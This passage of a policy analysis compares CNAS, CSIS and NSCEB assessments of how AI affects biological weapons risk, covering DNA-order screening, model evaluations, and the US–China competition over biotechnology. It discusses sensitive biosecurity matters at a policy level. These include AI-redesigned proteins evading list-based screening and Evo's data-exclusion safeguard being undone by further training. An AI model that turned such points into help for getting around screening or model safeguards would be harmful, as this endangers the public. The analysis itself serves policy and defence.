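| AI has substantially reduced the hands-on experience that dangerous work requires | Wider screening at DNA companies, cloud laboratories and benchtop synthesizers |

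A dangerous answer from a chatbot would not set off any of these. Panjabi looks for signs that AI can help someone move from a digital design to laboratory work, the same boundary that Batalis drew for CSET. This would keep officials from treating every alarming test score as an emergency, and from dismissing a real change because the last warning came to nothing.

Holding the responses in reserve is harder to defend, because some of them must exist before the triggers can work. A DNA company would struggle to recognize an AI-generated sequence without the marking and tracing tools that are supposed to follow its discovery. Independent testing is one of the main ways anyone would learn that a beginner had succeeded with AI's help. Panjabi himself says that the remaining physical barriers show where the country can reduce the risk while that is still possible, and he notes that a bipartisan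 Senate bill on screening has not moved since January. His list makes more sense as a set of preparations to begin now, with stricter steps, such as limits on a model's release, saved for when a trigger is met.

Panjabi's triggers would also be harder to apply to AI than to influenza, his example. Everyone in the Situation Room knew what spread between people meant, and health officials could look for it in hospital records. "Substantially reduced" has no such agreed meaning. Evidence about a beginner's laboratory skills would come from a trial lasting months or from actual misuse, which the AI company would probably see first. Anthropic disclosed the five cases Panjabi mentions after finding them and banning the accounts. A government that relied on his triggers would need companies to report such cases promptly, which a voluntary accord cannot compel.

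## How do CNAS and CSIS assess the risk to national security?

Panjabi's idea of agreeing on warning signs in advance had a precedent. In August 2024, Bill Drexel and Caleb Withers of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) listed four technical capabilities for officials to watch, because they thought nobody could predict when AI would make a biological catastrophe more likely. A year later, Georgia Adamson and Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) were more willing to make a prediction, and expected chatbots to soon make bioterrorism much easier. AI had improved in the meantime, but the two pairs also worried about different attackers.

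### Accidents, states and terrorists

In CNAS's *AI and the Evolution of Biological National Security Risks* (2024), Drexel and Withers first describe the dangers that existed without AI and sort them by source. They think policymakers have long underrated accidents by well-meaning scientists. High-risk laboratories have multiplied, dangerous incidents have become more frequent, and COVID-19 may have started with one.

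States, above all the Soviet Union, have built the largest biological weapons programs. But a contagious weapon is hard to aim and may infect the attacker's own army and population, so Drexel and Withers think a large attack by a state is unlikely in the near term. Terrorists and lone attackers have fewer inhibitions. They have tried repeatedly but had little success because the work is difficult. Jeff Alstott, a former technology director at the National Security Council, told a Senate subcommittee in 2023 that classified records described "fairly recent close-ish calls" involving such groups. Outsiders can't check this, and "close-ish" is vague.

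Experts disagree most about these nonstate attackers. Skeptics cite the many ways an attempt can fail and the lack of a major attack in recent decades, while others cite scientists who have made powerful viruses from commercially available supplies. Drexel and Withers leave the dispute unresolved, but they consider it less controversial that the United States could not handle a large outbreak from any source, which is a reason to improve defenses whoever is right about terrorists.

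Following their earlier CNAS report *Catalyzing Crisis*, Drexel and Withers then examine AI's new abilities, how it can fail, what happens when people build it into larger systems, and the conditions in which companies develop it. Much writing on AIxBio covers only the new abilities. The other three areas include dangers that don't require an attacker. A drug-design program might steer honest researchers toward a compound with harmful side effects, an automated laboratory might have accidents like those in other complex automated systems, and companies in a race might neglect safety, a danger they consider acute in China.

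Of AI's new abilities, CNAS worries most about chatbots' growing ability to work out why an experiment failed, because it could speed up a nonstate group's work. A more speculative danger is that AI will help states make biological weapons that affect only certain genetic groups or places. Such targeting would remove the main practical reason states have had for not using biological weapons, so Drexel and Withers take the danger seriously even though scientists may never solve the technical problems.

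CNAS (2024) judged AI's effect so far to be "marginal," citing four studies published between June 2023 and January 2024. All four tested chatbots that companies have since replaced several times. In its announcement, CNAS called the threat "largely speculative" but said existing safeguards already needed significant updates. Both can be true because the gaps in screening and outbreak response existed before chatbots did.

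### The four capabilities since 2024

The first capability on the CNAS list, a general model's ability to give useful instructions for advanced experiments, has probably changed the most. In April 2025, researchers reported that OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94 percent of expert virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory procedures, the skill that worried Drexel and Withers. By July 2026, the Commission on Biodefense had concluded, in the Atlantic Council's update to the Apollo Program, that language models could give "meaningful technical guidance" at every stage of engineering a pathogen. Test scores can mislead, as FAS staff warned, but officials who followed the CNAS list would have noticed the change within a year.

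Drexel and Withers also wanted officials to watch whether cloud laboratories and automation reduce the need for hands-on skill. Access has become easier. According to NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026), more companies now offer biological design through ordinary web pages, and "AI scientist" chatbots have multiplied. NTI's *Risky Business* warns that cloud laboratories connected to biological AI models can run experiments at a scale and pace that existing safeguards were not designed for. But the number of services doesn't show how much skill a customer still needs. Measuring that skill is harder than testing a chatbot's answers, because someone has to watch people of different abilities do real experiments.

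The third item is research on why some people's genes make them more vulnerable to a disease, which someone could misuse to aim a weapon at them. In October 2025 the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University, published an argument that genetic targeting long seemed hypothetical but now needs "careful reconsideration". The reason it gave was the growing precision of gene editing for medical treatment, not AI. The argument is not evidence that anyone has such a weapon. Human populations overlap genetically, so a weapon aimed at one group would probably harm people outside it.

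The last item is precise engineering of viruses. In March 2025 the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine found that design tools could produce fairly simple structures such as molecules, but not a pathogen that reproduces itself. They doubted that enough viral data existed to train a model to do so. By August 2026 AI-generated viruses were in the news, mostly as possible medical tools. This is a real change in what skilled people can do. No one has publicly shown that AI can make a virus both more contagious and more deadly, as CNAS feared, and few responsible scientists would try.

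### What became of the CNAS recommendations

Drexel and Withers recommended stronger screening at cloud laboratories and DNA suppliers, regular tests of general models, more investment in technical safeguards, and more flexible biodefense. They suggested licensing a few very dangerous design tools if such tools began to appear.

Testing has advanced furthest. The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute, evaluates commercial models before release, and the largest AI companies test their own. But the Belfer Center still describes the safeguards on advanced models as mostly voluntary, and says DNA screening is not mandatory across the whole private market. CNAS also wanted tests to cover the full process of making and using a weapon, but much of the published testing covers planning, because graders can score a written plan quickly.

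The technical safeguards CNAS had in mind included better controls on models that people use over the internet and "unlearning," which means removing dangerous knowledge from a model after training. Several companies now limit their most capable models to vetted users, which works only while the models stay on the companies' own computers.

The government has moved away from the flexible biodefense that Drexel and Withers wanted. The Department of Health and Human Services has stopped funding research on mRNA vaccines, according to a CSIS working group. These vaccines are flexible because they rely on a reusable platform.

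Licensing is still only a proposal. Drexel and Withers sensibly attached a condition to it, since licensing harmless tools would needlessly burden scientists. But if officials wait until a published tool turns out to be dangerous, the license will come too late for the copies already in circulation. The condition would work better if someone tested the largest tools before release, which is close to what CSIS proposed a year later.

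### The CSIS case that barriers are falling

Adamson and Allen wrote CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* in August 2025, a month after the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan. They begin with the staff and money needed to develop biological weapons. The American program in the Second World War employed about 4,500 people and cost $60 million, and Japan's employed about 3,000. In the 1990s the cult Aum Shinrikyo carried out many of the same steps with fewer than two dozen technical members. In 2017 two Canadian scientists recreated the extinct horsepox virus for about $100,000, in research meant to improve vaccines and cancer treatments.

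These cases are not closely comparable. The wartime programs were meant to supply armies. Aum's biological attacks failed. The Canadians were experts who made a virus for research and had no need to turn it into a weapon or spread it. The cases show that skilled people can make a pathogen with much less money than before. They are weaker evidence that unskilled people can carry out an attack, and none of them involved AI.

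CSIS relies mainly on evidence from AI companies to assess how much AI adds to the risk. In February 2025 OpenAI reported that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. In July it applied its "high" risk category to a new ChatGPT agent as a precaution. Anthropic ran a trial in which participants planned how to develop and acquire a biological weapon with a model's help, and treated a score of 80 percent as a sign of a substantial increase in risk. One employee scored 91 percent, but the average was below the threshold. The high score might reflect what that person already knew. It still matters because an average can hide the few people a model helps most, and a few people are enough to carry out an attack.

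The companies' statements are hard to weigh because a company may exaggerate the danger to make its product seem powerful, or play it down to avoid regulation. Adamson and Allen's best argument, that assessments quickly go out of date, does not depend on trusting any one statement. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, a December 2024 review that found no immediate risk, relied partly on an OpenAI test from January 2024 and an Anthropic assessment from June. Within about a year, both companies had raised their estimates of the danger. The review may have been right when it came out, and it drew no conclusions about future models, but a policymaker who read it in the summer of 2025 would have been relying on old results.

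Adamson and Allen are more cautious about design tools. Their main example is Evo 2, which the nonprofit Arc Institute, Stanford University and the chip company Nvidia released in February 2025. Its developers trained it on more than 128,000 genomes, and it reportedly predicts with 90 percent accuracy whether mutations in a breast-cancer gene are harmful. Adamson and Allen agree with the National Academies that such tools cannot yet design a pandemic pathogen from scratch. But one expert they do not name expected substantial improvement within three to five years as companies collect better data.

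CSIS's own figures make the trend less clear. The computing power used to train the leading design tools grew nearly 21-fold a year from 2017 to 2021, but only two- to threefold a year afterward. Adamson and Allen answer that security planners can't prepare only for attacks that have already happened, and cite Pearl Harbor and September 11. That is true, but the same argument would justify preparing for any attack someone can imagine, so it does not help an official decide whether to spend money on the risk from design tools before chatbots or vaccines.

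### Why CSIS finds the safeguards insufficient

Government guidance tells DNA companies to check orders mainly against regulated agents. The domestic list has 63 of these, and the number rises to about 150 when export controls apply. Adamson and Allen worry that an AI tool could design a dangerous organism that is on no list. Their closest evidence is an early version of Wittmann and colleagues' study of AI-redesigned proteins.

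That study supports CSIS only in part. The researchers' fixes raised detection to as much as 97 percent, so an update solved most of the immediate problem. An entirely new organism would be harder to catch, but CSIS says today's tools can't design one. The researchers expect that comparing sequences will not be enough in the long run. Adamson and Allen are therefore right about the long-term weakness of list-based screening, though their example of the 64th organism makes its failure sound more imminent than it was.

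They also make an economic argument unrelated to AI. Federal guidance leaves most screening details to companies. A company that screens carefully pays for staff and software, while a careless competitor can charge less or deliver faster. Customers can also order from countries with weaker standards. Companies are unlikely to solve this problem voluntarily, because each one that spends more on screening puts itself at a disadvantage.

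Voluntary safeguards on design tools are weaker still, and most tools have none. Evo's developers left viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of its training data, but within weeks of the first version's release, other scientists had added data on viruses that infect humans. The viruses were benign and the scientists meant no harm, but their work showed that the safeguard was easy to undo. The developers used the same method for Evo 2 and acknowledged that further training might get around it. Adamson and Allen note that this would still take real expertise, so the weakness helps skilled attackers more than beginners.

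### Recommendations by agency

The CSIS plan would give most of the work to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that develops measurement standards, and to CAISI, which is part of NIST. NIST is already working on test data for DNA screening and on requirements for a database of dangerous sequences. The AI Action Plan gave both bodies more to do, but the president's 2026 budget proposed cutting NIST's funding by $325 million, which CSIS put at nearly 30 percent. The proposal would also reportedly eliminate almost 500 jobs. Adamson and Allen asked Congress to reject the cut and preferably to increase the funding.

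Adamson and Allen wanted CAISI to test the most powerful design tools, with help from TRAINS, an interagency task force that tests AI for national security risks, and from similar institutes abroad. Only tools above a certain size, measured by training data or computing power, would need testing. This would spare most university laboratories, but a small tool built for one purpose could be more dangerous than a large general one. CAISI's mandate emphasized commercial systems, but a nonprofit and a university had helped to build Evo 2, so they asked the center to read "commercial" broadly enough to include such tools.

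The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) would plan a standard screening system that uses AI to predict what a sequence does, as well as what it resembles. The system would log harmless orders and let them through. An order somewhat similar to a known agent would lead to questions for the customer, and a more dangerous one would require proof of credentials or government approval. If the AI confidently predicted a pandemic-scale danger, the company would stop the order and alert the authorities.

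No existing model can reliably make such predictions. To recognize dangerous viruses, a model would have to learn what makes them dangerous, which is the information that Evo's developers deliberately left out. The screening model would therefore need strict security, and the government might have to run it or approve everyone who does.

CSIS did not ask for a law requiring screening. In May 2025 President Trump had ordered a revised framework that would cover buyers without federal funding, and Adamson and Allen expected it to close that gap. The policy that followed in November 2026 still works mainly through federal funding.

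### The two assessments side by side

| | CNAS, August 2024 | CSIS, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Actor feared | Nonstate attackers first, then careless scientists, and states if weapons become easier to aim | Terrorists, including people with little training |
| AI tool feared | Chatbots that help with failed experiments; automated laboratories and design tools later | Chatbots very soon; design tools within several years |
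| Time scale | No forecast, but four capabilities to watch | "Near-term" for chatbots; three to five years for much better design tools |
| Confidence | Low: effects marginal so far, the worst outcomes speculative | High about the direction, with current limits acknowledged |
| Remedy | Screening, tests of general models, technical safeguards, flexible biodefense, possible licensing | Money for NIST and CAISI, tests of design tools, AI-based screening |

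CNAS and CSIS differ in their confidence about chatbots mostly because chatbots improved in the year between their reports. When Drexel and Withers wrote for CNAS, published trials had found little or no benefit to an attacker. Adamson and Allen, writing for CSIS, could cite the virology test and new warnings from two leading companies. Drexel and Withers would probably have dropped the word "marginal" if they had written in August 2025, because the first capability on their list had improved so much.

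The gap between the publication dates explains less of the disagreement about biological design tools. Evo 2 was much more capable than its predecessor, but both institutes accepted that AI could not yet design a pandemic virus. They disagreed about how to treat the uncertainty. Drexel and Withers called attempts to predict the timing of a catastrophe "a fool's errand," while Adamson and Allen published an expert's estimate of three to five years. A forecast is more useful for setting a budget, but this one rests largely on a single anonymous source.

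CNAS and CSIS recommend different remedies largely because they consider different threats. CNAS included accidents and states, so it needed measures that work after a pathogen has spread, whoever released it, and it had a reason to follow research on genetic vulnerability. CSIS considered only terrorists and looked for points where the government could stop them before they had a weapon. Its three recommendations do not cover vaccines, drugs or outbreak detection, and they would do little about a laboratory accident or a state that makes its own DNA.

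Politics may explain the remaining differences between the two. CNAS published under a Democratic administration whose vice president had warned of AI-made biological weapons. CSIS addressed a Republican administration that was suspicious of regulation. Its report quoted the administration's AI Action Plan at the start and promised a "high-return, low-cost" strategy with little burden on companies. That may be why CSIS proposed testing but not licensing, although it described the danger as nearer than CNAS had.

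CSIS's recommendations also fit its evidence poorly in one respect. Its strongest evidence concerns chatbots that advise beginners, but two of its three recommendations deal with design tools and DNA screening. CSIS addresses chatbots mainly by asking for funding for CAISI, which tests them. Screening would still catch some beginners, because they would have to order materials, but CSIS proposes no minimum standard for chatbot safeguards.

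### What the institutes have published since

CNAS has continued to work on the subject partly through diplomacy. With INHR, which has an office in Geneva, it hosts an unofficial dialogue on military AI for experts from 13 countries, including China and Russia. A working group from that dialogue drew up the 20 proposals in the INHR/CNAS trilateral dialogue's *Recommendations to Governments on Mitigating AIxBio Risks*. The proposals call for governments to test models in combination with robots and other tools, instead of one model at a time, and to consider when to limit the release of models trained on sensitive biological data. They also call for testers to avoid laboratory checks that could create something dangerous. Fifteen organizations endorsed the text, including the Council on Strategic Risks and a biosafety center at Tianjin University in China. CNAS experts helped draft it, but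 CNAS does not endorse documents as an institution, so the text is not evidence of an official CNAS position.

A February commentary by CNAS (2026) puts more emphasis on competition. It argues that American leadership in biotechnology will depend on treating biological data as secure national infrastructure, and calls for better data for training AI models. But the shortage of suitable data is also one of the main limits on design tools' ability to produce dangerous viruses. Large collections of data on viruses would weaken that limit unless someone controlled who could use them, though better data on human disease or crops need not.

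CSIS returned to biology on February 4, 2026, with *Protecting Americans from Biological Threats*. It came from a different part of CSIS, the Bipartisan Alliance for Global Health Security, which CSIS describes as a group of members of Congress, senior leaders and experts. Paul Friedrichs, J. Stephen Morrison, Michaela Simoneau and Sophia Hirshfield wrote it. Adamson and Allen had thanked the last three for help with the 2025 report, so the two publications are not fully independent.

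The CSIS working group's best-known proposal is a White House Office of Biopreparedness within the National Security Council. It would combine the agencies' biodefense spending into one plan for Congress, review the country's vaccines and drugs each year, and coordinate the response to an outbreak. The White House already had a pandemic office, which Friedrichs ran under President Biden, but by August 2025 its top official had resigned, leaving it without a leader. The group wanted the new office to have budget authority like that of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the spy agencies. That authority might give it more influence than the pandemic office had, but a president could still ignore it.

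The group also wanted the intelligence office to restore a unit that had tracked biological threats and to assess each year how AI is changing them. OSTP would work with AI companies on safety practices, including ways to monitor compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention. A new body in the Commerce Department, an idea from the NSCEB, would oversee biosafety and biosecurity. The group would replace BioWatch with a wider system, run by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, that includes monitoring of wastewater and travelers.

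The CSIS group treats AI as one of several causes of danger, alongside new high-containment laboratories, natural outbreaks and foreign weapons programs. Its more immediate complaint is that the president's 2026 budget proposed cutting, by its count, $3.4 billion from about $30.3 billion in biodefense spending. That figure leaves out larger cuts to the public health and research agencies that biodefense depends on. Every administration since 1996 has issued a biodefense plan, and none has fully carried one out. This history supports the call for an office with power over budgets, but it is also a reason to doubt that another plan will do better.

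Al Mauroni, a longtime writer on defense against weapons of mass destruction, questioned the group's method and terms of reference in *U.S. Biopreparedness Needs Direction, But Does This Study Provide It?* He also found it odd to offer advice to an administration that had just cut nearly every area of health policy. The report's 40 signatories show that many experts can support the same list, but not that the list is in the right order. Their support is also little evidence about the risk from AI, which the group mostly took as given.

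One of the group's requests was to renew the Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act, the law behind the national medical stockpile and the federal agency that pays for emergency vaccines and drugs. Friedrichs and Hirshfield were still asking Congress to renew it in an October 19, 2026 commentary, listed on CSIS's *Health Security* page and timed to the 25th anniversary of the anthrax attacks.

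## Why do some in Washington treat AI and biology as a contest with China?

CNAS and CSIS studied who might use AI to cause a biological disaster. Many members of Congress worry more that China will overtake the United States in biotechnology, and care about AI mainly because it speeds up research. The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB) did the most to shift the discussion toward competition with China, and the change is visible in its own publications.

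### A commission with orders to keep the lead

Congress created the NSCEB in the defense authorization law for fiscal year 2022 to review how emerging biotechnology affects national security and recommend ways to preserve American dominance in the field. Four of its 11 commissioners are sitting members of Congress, two from each party, and the others come from industry, universities and government. Senator Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, is the chair. Given its mandate, the commission was always likely to write about American leadership. It left the full range of biological threats to the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense to avoid duplicating that group's work.

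Misuse was still prominent in NSCEB's early work. In *White Paper 3* (2024), its staff adopted Batalis's distinction between tools and users and added a third factor, the user's intent. They thought language models did not significantly increase the risk of a biological weapon at that time, but acknowledged that few studies had measured the danger. One company had already built a chatbot that could run a set of design tools, although only its employees could use it.

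NSCEB's *White Paper 1* (2024), from the same series, also opens with the need to keep the United States at the forefront of AIxBio. The series ended with policy options on January 31, 2024. The next day the commission's vice chair, Rozo (2024), testified about American competitiveness before another congressional body, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission. That spring the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2024), writing with FAS and two other organizations, welcomed the inclusion of protection against misuse as one of three pillars in NSCEB's interim plan. Only one of the 49 recommendations in NSCEB's final report a year later called directly for safe, secure and responsible research, and it was in a chapter titled "Out-Innovate Our Strategic Competitors."

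Eric Schmidt, an NSCEB commissioner and former chief executive of Google, connects the NSCEB to an older campaign about AI. He chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which was the model for the NSCEB, according to ChinaTalk's *A Biotech Strategy Toolkit*. He then founded the Special Competitive Studies Project, a nonprofit that continues the AI commission's work on technological competition with China. The project held its AI+ Biotechnology Summit in Washington two days after the NSCEB released its final report, and Bio.News' *NCSEB report urges support in U.S. biotech competitiveness* describes the report as a focus of the event. John Crowley, who runs the biotechnology industry's main trade association, discussed the report there. He had praised it as a way to unlock private investment, which his association's members would receive.

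CNAS and Anna Puglisi, a senior fellow at CSET in 2023, have also helped to make the case. In *China's Biotechnology Goals*, an essay for the National Bureau of Asian Research, Puglisi (2024) called universities, research and commerce a new "geopolitical battlespace," with biotechnology at the front. The CNAS commentary of February 2026 took a similar view, calling for biological data to be treated as national infrastructure.

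### What the commission claimed in 2025

NSCEB's *Charting the Future of Biotechnology* (2025) concluded that China was close to dominating biotechnology after making it a priority for 20 years. It warned that the United States had three years to act or risk a setback from which it might never recover. The commissioners wanted to make American companies innovate faster and to "slow China down." Their main request was at least $15 billion in federal money over five years, which they hoped would attract more private capital.

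They illustrated the danger with a story in which Chinese researchers discover a cure for cancer and Americans come to depend on it. During a crisis over Taiwan, Beijing stops the supply, and crowds in the United States demand that the president abandon the island. The harm in this story comes from losing access to a medicine, not from a pathogen, which is a very different fear from the one that led Batalis to draw her two pathways.

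The commission argues that AI may let people design living systems before they fully understand them, because it can find patterns in biological data without that understanding. Biologists have never been able to design living systems as reliably as engineers design bridges, because cells are too complicated. AlphaFold is the commission's best example of what AI can do. Its developers could train it only because scientists had spent decades depositing carefully checked protein structures in a public database. Whoever has the best data should therefore get the best models, and the commissioners think China understands this better than the United States does.

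They asked Congress to have the Department of Energy build a Web of Biological Data, a single place where researchers could find standardized data from many sources. NIST would write standards to make the data usable for training AI. The Interior Department would sequence the genes of plants, animals and microbes on public lands, and the National Science Foundation would pay for at least five new cloud laboratories to produce more data. Congress would also check whether existing rules keep China from getting bulk data about Americans.

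### From report to law

The commission's staff spent the next year helping turn this plan into legislation. By January 1, 2026, Congress had acted on 32 provisions that matched the recommendations, and 21 of them had become law, according to NSCEB's *Shaping the Future of Biotechnology* (2026). Few advisory bodies have a comparable record, though a provision can be as minor as one sentence in a defense bill asking for a plan.

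The best-known law of this kind is the BIOSECURE Act, which took effect as part of the annual defense authorization in December 2025. According to *Biosecurity 2026*, the reading list for the Livermore workshop (Graham, Keay and colleagues, 2026), the White House budget office designates "biotechnology companies of concern," and federal agencies may not buy equipment or services from those companies or sign contracts with anyone who uses them. An American drugmaker that sells to the government and hires a designated Chinese contractor could have to drop either the contractor or its government sales. The NSCEB had asked for a ban of this type eight months earlier.

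The BIOSECURE Act's reach depends on which companies the government names. The Pentagon keeps a separate list of Chinese military companies. It now includes the genetics companies BGI, MGI and Novogene, the cell-storage company Origincell, and WuXi AppTec, a large contract manufacturer. Being on that list does not restrict a company's trade, but it can have consequences under the act, according to Mondaq's *Recent Federal Developments Targeting China-Linked Companies And Overseas Biotechnology Investments And Collaboration*. Of these companies, WuXi AppTec matters most to American companies. In a 2024 industry survey that the NSCEB cited, 79 percent of US biopharmaceutical companies depended on Chinese contractors for some manufacturing. After the commission's report came out, analysts at the investment bank Jefferies told clients that investors could not decide whether the report was good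 or bad for American biotechnology, according to BioSpace's *Amid Trade Tensions, Commission Warns China is ‘Dangerously Close’ to Overtaking US*.

In September 2026, NSCEB members introduced two more bills just before the commission was due to dissolve. Its founding law gave it 18 months after the final report. Young and Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, sponsored the bills in the Senate, and two commissioners, Stephanie Bice and Ro Khanna, sponsored them in the House with Scott Peters. National Law Review describes what each would do.

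The Protecting Biotechnology and Biomanufacturing as Critical Infrastructure Act would give the Department of Homeland Security 45 days to plan how to include biotechnology companies in its existing programs for protecting things like power plants and hospitals, without creating a new category for them. The Protecting Biological Data as Critical Infrastructure Act would put the department's cybersecurity agency in charge of securing systems that hold genetic sequences and other sensitive biometric data. Both bills aim to stop theft and sabotage, and neither, as summarized, deals with what an AI model can do with the data.

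Other lawmakers have targeted investment. The Biotech Investment National Security Act, introduced in June 2026, would let the Treasury review American licensing deals, joint ventures and share purchases involving Chinese biotechnology companies, according to Fierce Biotech's *As China biotech crackdown calls reverberate in Washington, the pushback gets louder*. A group representing midsize American companies supported the goal but asked for a narrower approach that would spare legitimate partnerships. The bill that comes closest to linking concerns about competition and weapons, introduced by Representative Sheri Biggs in October, would require a Pentagon strategy on foreign adversaries' biotechnology, including their development of biological agents, according to Bergeson & Campbell's *House Bills Targeting Chinese Technology In U.S. Defense Systems Would Address Biotechnology* (2026).

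The case for treating AI and biology as a contest with China rests on three claims: that biotechnology will decide military and economic power, that China is catching up or already ahead, and that rules which slow American companies help China. The evidence for each is quite different, though people often accept the three together.

### Will biotechnology decide which country is stronger?

The economic version is more convincing. In 2024 China cut off American access to gallium and germanium, two metals that chipmakers need, so the fear that it would do the same with medicines is reasonable. According to a law firm's summary, Mondaq's *Biotechnology And National Security*, China controls 94 percent of the raw or starting materials for amoxicillin, a common antibiotic, and 70 percent of those for acetaminophen. But both drugs are decades old, and China's control of their supply did not come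 from AI or gene editing. The commissioners themselves said biotechnology alone would not fix the supply of generic drugs.

Some who see a contest with China cite an estimate that, by the end of the decade, manufacturers will use biological methods in more than a third of traditional industries, which are together worth nearly $30 trillion. That figure can mislead because it is the value of the industries, which is much larger than the value of whatever part biology ends up producing.

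The military version of the argument relies heavily on things that do not exist. The commissioners warn of Chinese soldiers with edited genes and brain implants who would make drones seem "quaint." Their evidence that China might attempt this includes the scientist who made the first gene-edited babies in 2018, but he was trying to make the children resistant to infection, and the Chinese authorities imprisoned him. Using biology to make fuel, blood substitutes or chemicals for munitions near a battlefield is more plausible, but it would help supply an army, not decide a war.

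The weakest part of the claim is that a country that falls behind can never catch up. The commissioners' own example contradicts it. Americans flew the first airplane, fell behind in military aviation before the First World War, and recovered in time to benefit enormously in the Second. China also caught up from far behind. Its entire pharmaceutical industry spent about $7.5 billion on research in 2017, according to Brookings (2020), while the Swiss company Roche alone spent about $11 billion the next year. If China could close a gap like that in a decade, it is hard to see why the United States could not.

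### Is China ahead?

China's rise in drug development is well documented. The table combines figures from the commission's final report, the NSCEB staff discussion paper *The Future of U.S.–China Biotechnology Competition* (2025), and a letter by Representative John Moolenaar, chair of the House committee on China, as reported in Kalinga TV's *US panel flags China’s state-backed bid to lead global biotechnology sector*.

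| Measure | Change | Caution |
|---|---|---|
| Highly cited papers in synthetic biology | From 2010 to 2023 the US share fell from 45 to 7 percent and China's rose from 13 to 60 percent | Scientists tend to cite colleagues in their own country |
| New clinical trials by Chinese companies | 3 percent of the world's total in 2013, 28 percent in 2023 | Counts trials whatever their size or result |
| Trials listed in 2024 | More than 7,100 in China, about 6,000 in the United States | Multinational companies ran only 14.3 percent of those in China |
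| Drug licensing deals worth $50 million or more | None with Chinese companies in 2020, 48 percent in 2025 | The buyers, many of them American, gain rights to the drugs |
| Government-guided investment funds | Almost $1 trillion over a decade | Covers all strategic technologies |

These figures show that Chinese companies now invent drugs that others want to buy, which was rare ten years ago, but nearly all of the figures are about medicine. ChinaTalk criticized the commission for using "biotech" too broadly, without separating research from regulation or drugs from farming. The distinction matters in reading the table, because a lead in cancer drugs is weak evidence of a lead in biological design tools. On AI itself, the commission mostly offers examples, such as a very large model from BioMap, a company started by the head of the Chinese technology group Baidu. The claim that the model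 is the largest of its kind is BioMap's own.

Other claims are weaker. The commissioners cite a 400-fold increase in China's spending on drug research over the past decade. Brookings put that spending at about $5.5 billion in 2014, and 400 times that would be more than $2 trillion a year. Either the commission counted something much narrower than "drug research" suggests or the figure is wrong. Staff also repeated a claim that every innovative American company has a Chinese "shadow" copying its work, though they said they could not verify it.

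The commissioners are somewhat inconsistent about who is ahead. In their opening letter, they write that the United States is falling behind in key areas, but in later chapters they write that it still leads in research and that its lead is slipping. The United States still has more biotechnology companies and patents than any other country, and its capital markets are four times the size of China's. The fairest reading is that China has caught up in drug development, leads in some kinds of research, and trails in others.

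A company's nationality is not always clear. The commission presents Insilico Medicine, which announced the first drug designed entirely by AI, as a company with research facilities in Hong Kong. Insilico's chief executive told NBC DFW that its team is spread across China, North America and the Middle East. A policy that slows China would also slow part of that team.

### Do safety rules help China?

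The commissioners complain about the slow approval of new products, but they never say that the United States should neglect safety because China is gaining. They have evidence that speed matters. Since 2018, a company in China has been able to start a clinical trial if the regulator raises no objection within a set period. Before that, approval often took more than a year. NSCEB staff credit this change with much of the growth in Chinese trials.

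Those rules are about whether a drug is safe to give to patients. Testing an AI model for dangerous biological knowledge, or checking who is ordering DNA, addresses a different problem, and evidence about drug trials does not show that such checks would make the country lose its lead. Congress has not required either check across the private market, so they can't explain any ground that American companies have already lost. China's reforms also went beyond deregulation. It adopted international standards for trials in the same period, and staff say quality improved along with speed. China's 2020 biosecurity law also put much of the life sciences under tighter state control.

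Other American policies have probably done more than DNA screening to slow American biology. BioCentury's *U.S. risks ceding biotech to China, commission warns* pointed out that the commission finished its report before the Trump administration froze billions of dollars in university research funding and pushed out a quarter of the staff at the Food and Drug Administration. Someone who mainly wanted to beat China would worry about these decisions, and about the end of federal funding for mRNA vaccine research, long before worrying about DNA screening.

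The claim is strongest for the DNA companies. If American law required strict screening and Chinese law did not, some customers would switch to cheaper Chinese suppliers, as CSIS described. But a weak American rule would still leave dangerous sequences on the market, so the remedy is a common standard for both countries.

The commissioners also see a competitive reason to have safety rules. Scientists paused some of their own genetic research in the 1970s while they worked out safeguards, and technology leaders demanded a pause on large AI experiments after ChatGPT appeared. The commissioners argue that every sudden stop wastes time and money and erodes public trust. Rules set before an accident are less disruptive than a panic after one, and this would be true even if China had no biotechnology industry.

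### Does the contest extend to weapons?

In an October 2025 article that Graham and colleagues summarize, Glenn Cross and Seth Carus argue against inferring a race in biological weapons from the race in biotechnology. They think fears of an imminent arms race are overstated because governments have had trouble finding effective military uses for these weapons and a reputation for having them is politically damaging. Cross and Carus accept that AI and other new technologies can lower some barriers, but they think the main obstacles are testing a weapon in real conditions and delivering it. They would concentrate intelligence and defenses on a few "persistent problem actors" such as Russia and North Korea.

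Four months earlier Cross had written a more worried article about China with Al Mauroni, who later questioned the CSIS working group's method. They thought China's civilian industry and military had become so closely linked that Beijing could quickly turn ordinary research into tailored weapons if it chose. They also acknowledged that public sources do not prove that China has an active program. The two articles are compatible, because a country may be able to build a weapon but have little reason to want one. Planners can prepare for a country's ability to build a weapon without assuming that it intends to.

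The commission ties biodefense to leadership in biotechnology more closely than Cross does. Its members argue that the best deterrent is to master biotechnology, so that the country can prevent, detect and respond to any biological event. CSR would agree that the country needs those abilities, but a strong drug industry does not guarantee a good response. In 2020 the United States had the world's best vaccine developers but too few masks and tests. The commissioners also want the country to have "superior and overwhelming capabilities" while keeping its ban on biological weapons. Chinese officials who read that may distrust the American ban, just as American officials distrust China's.

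Competing with China also does not address the people CNAS and CSIS feared most, because a lead for American AI companies would not make a terrorist with a chatbot any less dangerous.

### The case for cooperation

Jack Goldsmith, who works on AI governance at the University of Technology Sydney, argues that open models threaten the United States and China alike. Goldsmith makes this argument in *Establishing US-China cooperation on open-source AI-biosecurity risks*, a 2026 paper for the Pacific Forum, a foreign policy institute in Honolulu. The people who adapt open models often work under false names. Leading American companies have described their biological safeguards at length, while many developers elsewhere have made no such commitments. Restricting only American models would therefore leave an attacker with many others to choose from.

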